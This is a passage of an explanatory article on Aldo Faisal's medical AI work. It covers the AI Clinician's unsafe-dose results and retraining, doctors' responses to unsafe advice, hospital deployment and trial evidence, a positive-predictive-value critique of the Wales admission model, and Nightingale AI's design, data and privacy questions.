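| Adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

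Doctors made these unsafe decisions 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician recommended them 20,079 times. The system did better than the doctors on three of the four types, and there was no significant difference on the other, the third in the table. Festor's team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, on top of the reward for survival. The retrained system recommended unsafe decisions 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors made them and 6% less often than the original system recommended them.

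This is a modest improvement, and the retrained system still recommended an unsafe dose at 1.9% of decision points. A penalty makes the system less likely to recommend a dose but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule could block all four decisions, but it would also block them for the few patients who need them, such as some people with bleeding around the brain, whose blood pressure doctors deliberately keep high.

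The comparison with doctors also overstates the system's advantage. Doctors are unlikely to have overlooked more than half of all cases of very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill, and suggested that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some dying patients whose active treatment had ended probably also remained in the data.

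The paper's argument that making the system safer reduced its performance only slightly again depends on off-policy evaluation. The original system scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If survival and death earned the same points as in 2018, a score of 0 would mean that half the patients died and 99.5 that almost none did, but only 19% of the Boston patients in the 2018 study died within 90 days. The counts of unsafe decisions are much better evidence than these scores.

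### How doctors respond to the advice

A recommendation can affect patients only if a doctor acts on it, so *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used the AI Clinician as the basis for a study of clinicians. Faisal's group also ran its own experiments. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both drugs for patients on a computer screen, using cases from a set of 24. For some cases, doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation listing the five most influential variables.

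The recommendation alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with those of doctors who saw only the data. Adding an explanation did not increase the shift, which was then 85 ml an hour. The results for vasopressors were similar. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, which is a problem for developers who use satisfaction surveys to judge explanations.

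Influencing doctors helps only if the advice is good, so the group next tested how doctors respond to unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician.

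Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine had been about to carry them out. The 92% in the paper's summary includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Doctors neither stopped nor referred about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The unsafe doses were extreme, and doctors would probably miss more errors if the doses were only slightly wrong. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so a hospital would lose part of the benefit of a good system.

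Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings for 19 of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that these doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but neither experiment showed that explanations help doctors catch a machine's mistakes.

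### From research system to hospital wards

By April 2026 the AI Clinician was running in four UK hospitals, where, according to Mundell, it was "routinely offering doctors treatment recommendations in conditions such as sepsis". In 2018 it had been a proof of concept. Mundell does not name the hospitals or report any effect on patients. He describes a system that builds a "digital twin" of each patient to compare possible treatments, so the installed version may differ considerably from the one in the published studies.

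A hospital could be using it either as a certified medical device or within a research study, and Mundell does not make clear which applies here.

Imperial has registered two studies in working intensive care units. The first is a "passive evaluation", according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists its expected enrolment as 15 at two sites. The second study runs the system in real time. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists it as not yet recruiting, but such listings are often out of date, and in 2023 Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as under way. Syfrah gives the sites as Imperial's hospitals and University College London Hospitals, and the design as observational.

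These studies can show whether the software works with live data and whether doctors use it, but they aren't designed to show that it saves lives. That would take a randomised trial, with about 5,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in hospital deaths from 16.4% to 14.4% by the usual statistical standards. One reason to insist on a trial is an alert system for kidney injury, cited by Festor and colleagues, that did well on past records and then made outcomes worse in hospitals. The evidence for similar tools is no stronger, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for managing fluids in sepsis, describes most of it as "retrospective and hypothesis-generating".

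The children's version needs its own evidence because the original study excluded everyone under 18, and normal blood pressure and drug doses change as a child grows. Imperial and the Children's Hospital of Orange County have pooled 56,000 records, which they can use to train a new model, but a model trained on past treatment decisions will face the same problems of confounding and sparse data.

Faisal has intended to sell the technology from the start. In 2018 he told Wighton that a technology can help patients only as a product that hospitals can prescribe, and "therefore we are seeking to commercialise". This is a reasonable argument, since a university can't easily maintain and certify software for hospitals indefinitely. But a commercial product could give him a financial interest in favourable results, and he is a senior author of the 2018 paper and a co-author of all four later studies.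 The team's 2019 declaration of interests included his funding from the healthcare company Fresenius Kabi, one co-author's job at Philips and another's funding from Philips, but not the plan to commercialise. An independent group should therefore run any trial that decides whether hospitals buy the system.

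## What Faisal says about trusting medical AI, and the Nightingale AI project

Faisal told Schenker in *Interview Of The Week* that "we are under pressure to automize everything". He called for "a requirement that humans be in the loop", meaning that people should stay involved in decisions that software could make alone. The interview is undated, but it describes him as director of a £20 million centre, so it probably took place before the second award in November 2023.

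The remark does not specify what the human should do. A doctor who approves every dose is in the loop, but arguably a doctor who is only alerted when something goes wrong is too. With the AI Clinician, a doctor approves every dose. Doctors in his group's simulated ward still let a few unsafe recommendations through, so a human check lowers the risk of harm without removing it.

His worry about public attitudes has changed. In 2024 he said that AI "can sound scary" but that the right uses could improve people's health and lower the cost of treatment, according to Whittall in *Leading Professor to advise German government on AI and healthcare*. In April 2026 he told Mundell that acceptance had spread so far that "people may trust AI too much". He attributed the spread to the pandemic, which he thinks achieved a decade's progress in a few months, and to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which patients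 and health workers now use in their private lives. The two remarks are compatible, since someone can be wary of an unfamiliar hospital system and still believe whatever a chatbot tells them about their symptoms.

### The German Ethics Council

Faisal joined the German Ethics Council in 2024. The Council advises the German parliament and government on questions in science, technology and health. Its 26 members include doctors, lawyers, theologians and philosophers, and each serves for four years.

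Faisal says in his Council profile that he is the first computer scientist and engineer on the Council. He also argues that people tend to react to AI after it arrives, and that developers should consider ethics "from the outset". The profile lists his interests on the Council as medical AI, digital health, neurotechnology and robotics, and the regulation of AI. It does not credit him with any Council report or recommendation.

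Whittall connects this view to the Centre, which works with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use. Faisal also told Whittall that independent scientists have "a critical role" in shaping the rules for medical AI.

Faisal is himself only partly independent. In a second *Interview Of The Week*, from 2025, he told Schenker that the AI Clinician now had a spin-out company, still in "stealth mode", with a chief executive from San Francisco. Another of his companies, Ethomix, uses AI to measure patients' movements so that drug trials can be smaller and shorter. Many people who know enough about medical AI to advise on it will have similar interests. The usual remedy is to declare those interests and stay out of decisions that affect them.

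All these remarks are about medicine and its regulation. In them, Faisal does not take a position on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems.

### What chatbots know about medicine

Faisal compares using ChatGPT for medical reasoning to asking "a literature student reading a medical textbook". He told Mundell that the student can answer questions in good English but lacks a medic's intuition. The software engineer Junade Ali made a similar distinction in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model* (2025), which collects comments on Foresight, a model trained on NHS records. Ali welcomed a purpose-built model and wanted a "health warning" on using general assistants to predict the future.

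The comparison is broadly right about training, because general chatbots learn mostly from text, although current ones also accept images. Its claim about ability doesn't follow from this. Textbooks, guidelines and case reports record much of what doctors have learned from experience, so a model could acquire some clinical judgement from them. It would have more trouble learning what rarely appears in print, such as how the blood results of thousands of ordinary patients changed from day to day.

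Settling the matter would require testing a general chatbot, a specialised model and doctors on the same cases. The cases would need to be realistic, because whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts, which a patient may forget to mention. Faisal cites no such test, and Mundell reports no results for the specialised model that Faisal proposes as the alternative. Any verdict on ChatGPT will also soon be out of date, because OpenAI keeps replacing the model behind it.

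That alternative is Nightingale AI, a project to build a foundation model for health. At its launch, Faisal said his team would train it "exclusively on healthcare data rather than generic text" (Raileanu, *Launching 'Nightingale AI'*). But that data includes the published medical literature, so Nightingale will also learn from textbooks. Faisal also suggests using it to improve NHS 111, the telephone and online advice service, and for that it will need ordinary language too. His co-lead, Marek Rei, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He says that many language models will try to answer medical questions, whereas Nightingale is designed to combine different types of medical data (Silverman, *Health model Nightingale AI powers ahead with new supercomputer time and data*).

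### The Wales prediction

Faisal's best-developed example of AI at national scale is a model that predicts who in Wales will need hospital care. He told Schenker in 2025 that its predictions reach three months ahead and are about 80% accurate. The model uses six indicators, including age, sex, economic status and the times of a patient's contacts with the health service, which he calls "a kind of Morse Code for health".

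The research appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Raileanu's *AI research may identify risk of emergency hospitalisation from admin data* reports that it used anonymised GP records from 1.37 million patients and was supported by the Centre's UKRI grant. Dates and times are attractive data because almost every health system stores them, while diagnoses and test results are often missing or wrong. Other researchers have worked on the same problem with different data. For example, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for Scotland.

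Faisal discussed whether to warn patients directly. Because the model is right for four patients in five, he said, "one of the five would be annoyed". This is a mistake about what accuracy measures. Accuracy covers everybody, including the large majority who receive no warning and stay out of hospital. A patient who gets a warning needs to know a different number, the share of warnings that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value:

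$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the proportion of people who will be admitted. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

Raileanu says the model works with "remarkable accuracy" but gives none of these figures, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 5% of people will be admitted and that sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Among 1,000 people:

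| | Will be admitted | Will not be admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 800 people, or 80%. But only 40 of its 230 warnings, about 17%, are right. Roughly five in six people who received a warning would not be admitted to hospital. If only 2% of people were admitted, the share of warnings that were right would fall to about 7.5%. Specificity would have to be about 99% for four in five warnings to be right, with 5% admitted and the same sensitivity.

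Another reason accuracy is a poor measure here is that a useless program could be 95% accurate by telling everyone they would stay out of hospital.

The model could still help a GP decide whom to see first, since in the example a flagged patient's risk is 17% and an unflagged patient's is 1.3%. A hospital planning its beds can also tolerate errors about individuals if the total is about right. Letters to patients are harder to justify, because a practice with 10,000 patients would send 2,300 letters, and about 1,900 would worry people who were not going to be admitted.

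The same arithmetic matters more for Faisal's other example, a study that looked for signs of ovarian cancer in women's supermarket loyalty card purchases. He told Schenker that AI could use the shopping of over 150 women to detect the disease eight months before diagnosis. Ovarian cancer is much rarer than a hospital admission, so a warning system for all shoppers would need extremely high specificity to keep most of its alarms from being false.

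### What Nightingale AI is meant to do

Faisal launched Nightingale AI on 4 March 2025 at the Francis Crick Institute in London. The UKRI AI Hub in Generative Models, a partnership of eight institutions, launched at the same event and helps fund the project, as does AI4Health. Silverman says doctoral researchers led by Faisal will train the model.

The team wants the model to read medical records, laboratory results, X-rays, other scans, genetic data and published research. Faisal also wants it to produce any of these. He told Mundell that if a doctor asked about giving an antibiotic to a patient with a chest infection, the model should predict what the patient's chest X-ray would look like after the course of treatment. For a patient about to have heart surgery, it should predict the heart trace after the operation.

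Silverman calls this a "world model", meaning one that learns how a situation changes over time. The project has not set out a detailed design in these announcements, but the general method is well known. Developers turn each patient's history into a sequence of events and train the model to predict the next one, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. The model then estimates

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, a_t)$$

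which is the probability of the patient's next state given the history so far and the latest treatment, *a*. To look further ahead, the model picks a likely next event, adds it to the history and predicts again. By repeating this thousands of times, it can estimate how often each outcome occurs. This is how a "digital twin" could work, and Faisal told Mundell that the NHS could have one for every patient.

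Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a prediction of this kind isn't the same as the effect of a treatment. This confounding problem also affected the AI Clinician. Scans and test results would help because they show more of what the doctor knew. Adding more patients with the same information missing from their records would not fix the problem, because the estimate would become more precise but still be wrong.

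Records from more patients do help with rare combinations of illness. The Innovator's *How Nightingale AI Could Help Usher In Personalized Medicine* gives the example of rheumatoid arthritis, where a common class of drugs fails in 40% of patients. A doctor treating someone who also has diabetes and depression may find no trial of patients with all three conditions. If one person in 100,000 has a particular combination, a set of 60,000 records will probably contain nobody with it, while half a billion records would contain about 5,000 such people.

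Faisal went much further when he told The Innovator that better understanding alone could raise life expectancy by two years, cut preventable deaths by 20% and halve burnout among clinicians. The article gives no calculation for these numbers. He also expects the model to come up with new ideas, as AI did in the board game Go. But a Go program can test a new move by simulating millions of games, whereas a medical model can only extrapolate the effects of an untried treatment from patients who received something else. Researchers would then have to test the treatment in a trial.

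Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology made the related point about Foresight that better prediction will not improve health by itself. Hospitals also need a treatment that works for the patients the model identifies, and the staff to provide it.

### Computing power, data and progress

In 2025 the UK government's Sovereign AI Unit gave the project one million hours of GPU time on Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. GPUs are the chips developers use to train large models. Silverman compares the award to the computing OpenAI used for its 2020 language model GPT-3, and Mundell calls it unprecedented for an academic project. The award is small compared with the computing leading companies now use. Faisal told Schenker that the project was making intense use of 5,000 GPUs, and at that rate a million hours would last just over eight days. The team expects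 to get more GPU time.

The amount of data is less clear. Faisal told Schenker in 2025 that the project already involved "millions" of anonymised records. The Innovator reported in an undated article that it was starting with 60,000 records that were already public. The millions may be records that partners had promised, and the 60,000 those ready for training. The plan is to expand to the whole UK population of about 65 million, then to the EU, whose new health data law will let researchers reuse certain patient records. The goal is to cover half a billion people by 2030.

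In April 2026 Mundell still described Nightingale as under development and wrote about what it could do "when operational". He did not mention a version that outsiders could use or an evaluation of one. The supercomputer award and the data agreements are progress towards building the model, but they are not evidence that it can predict an X-ray.

### Who would own it

Faisal compares Nightingale, a non-profit project, to Linux, the free operating system that many companies use and improve but none owns. He told Schenker that companies can support Nightingale and build on it but cannot own or access the data. The insurer Bupa is a sponsor. The Innovator says the project is also arranging sponsorships with drug and device companies that "will benefit its partners", but does not explain how.

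The comparison with Linux works for ownership but less well for openness. Anyone can download and inspect Linux, but if Imperial let anyone download a model trained on medical records, people could search it for traces of those patients. Imperial may therefore have to keep control of the model and let others send questions to it, which would make the model more like a public utility than Linux.

Faisal argues for national control because a few Silicon Valley companies dominate AI, and he wants Britain and Europe to have a health model that those companies cannot withdraw or reprice. He also argues that Europe has better data. An American cancer patient who becomes too ill to work may lose their job and insurance and then disappear from the records, so researchers never learn whether they survived. A national health service is much more likely to keep following the same patient and record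 the outcome.

This second argument is strong, because missing outcomes are a serious problem for any model that learns from outcomes. But the independence would be incomplete, because the project uses chips from Nvidia, an American company, and one of its main data partners is the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California. Public ownership would protect the UK against a company changing its terms, but not against a shortage of chips.

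### The dispute over NHS records

Faisal described Nightingale to Schenker as an effort to build the "first and largest" health foundation model. The word "first" is hard to defend because of Foresight, a separate project. When Foresight's developers announced it in May 2025, two months after Nightingale's launch, they had already used de-identified records from about 57 million people in England. Those records were simpler, mainly covering diagnoses and hospital admissions, and did not include doctors' notes or test results.

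The experts who commented for the Science Media Centre disagreed about whether others should follow this example. Prasanth Kamma, who designs health AI systems in the United States, thought it showed that the NHS could innovate "without compromising trust". Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute was much less comfortable. Even without names and addresses, such detailed records contain patterns that could identify a person. Rocher called privacy in powerful health models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted these models to stay under strict NHS control.

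Rocher's objection applies more strongly to Nightingale, which would add scans, genetic data and laboratory results. The rare combinations of illness that justify collecting half a billion records also make patients recognisable. Someone who knows that a neighbour has three unusual conditions may be able to find the neighbour's record without a name.

Whether a project needs patients' consent also depends on whether they can be identified. European and British data protection law does not cover truly anonymous information, so a project can use such information without asking each patient. If someone could reasonably work out who the patients are, the law applies, and the project needs a legal basis for using the data, though not always consent. Faisal talks of "data donations" and a "coalition of the willing", but the donors he describes are hospitals and health systems, so patients may never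 hear that their records were donated.

Another commentator, the security specialist Rimesh Patel, wanted Foresight to have a precisely stated purpose and to use only the data that purpose required. This is difficult for any foundation model, because much of its value lies in uses that nobody has specified yet. A sensible compromise would be to approve the training once, under strict conditions, and then review each use separately, because patients might accept a tool that helps their doctor choose a drug but object to one that helps an insurer set prices.

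Wahbi El-Bouri of the University of Liverpool pointed out that NHS records are often incomplete or wrong, and mostly describe people who already have a health problem. He thinks this makes the records unsuitable for learning how to prevent disease. Data from wearable devices, which interests Faisal, could partly address this, but people who buy fitness trackers are not typical of the population, and the devices would collect even more private information.

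### Nightingale's privacy measures

The project's main technical protection is federated learning. In the usual version, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A central computer averages the changes from all the hospitals and sends out an improved copy. The records never leave the hospital, so no single theft could expose all of them.

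This controls where the records go, but the model may still memorise unusual patients, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the changes a hospital sends back. The Innovator reports that a data protection officer therefore has to check the results by hand before they leave. That is slow, and would be much slower with hundreds of hospitals and repeated rounds of training. Faisal's team is working to automate these checks by giving the officers guarantees that the environment is secure.

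Automation may be necessary at the scale Faisal wants, but it is in tension with his call for humans in the loop. The officers would rely on a guarantee from the project whose work they are supposed to check. Before any hospital depends on that guarantee, an independent team could test it by trying to identify patients from a trained model and publishing how often the team succeeded.
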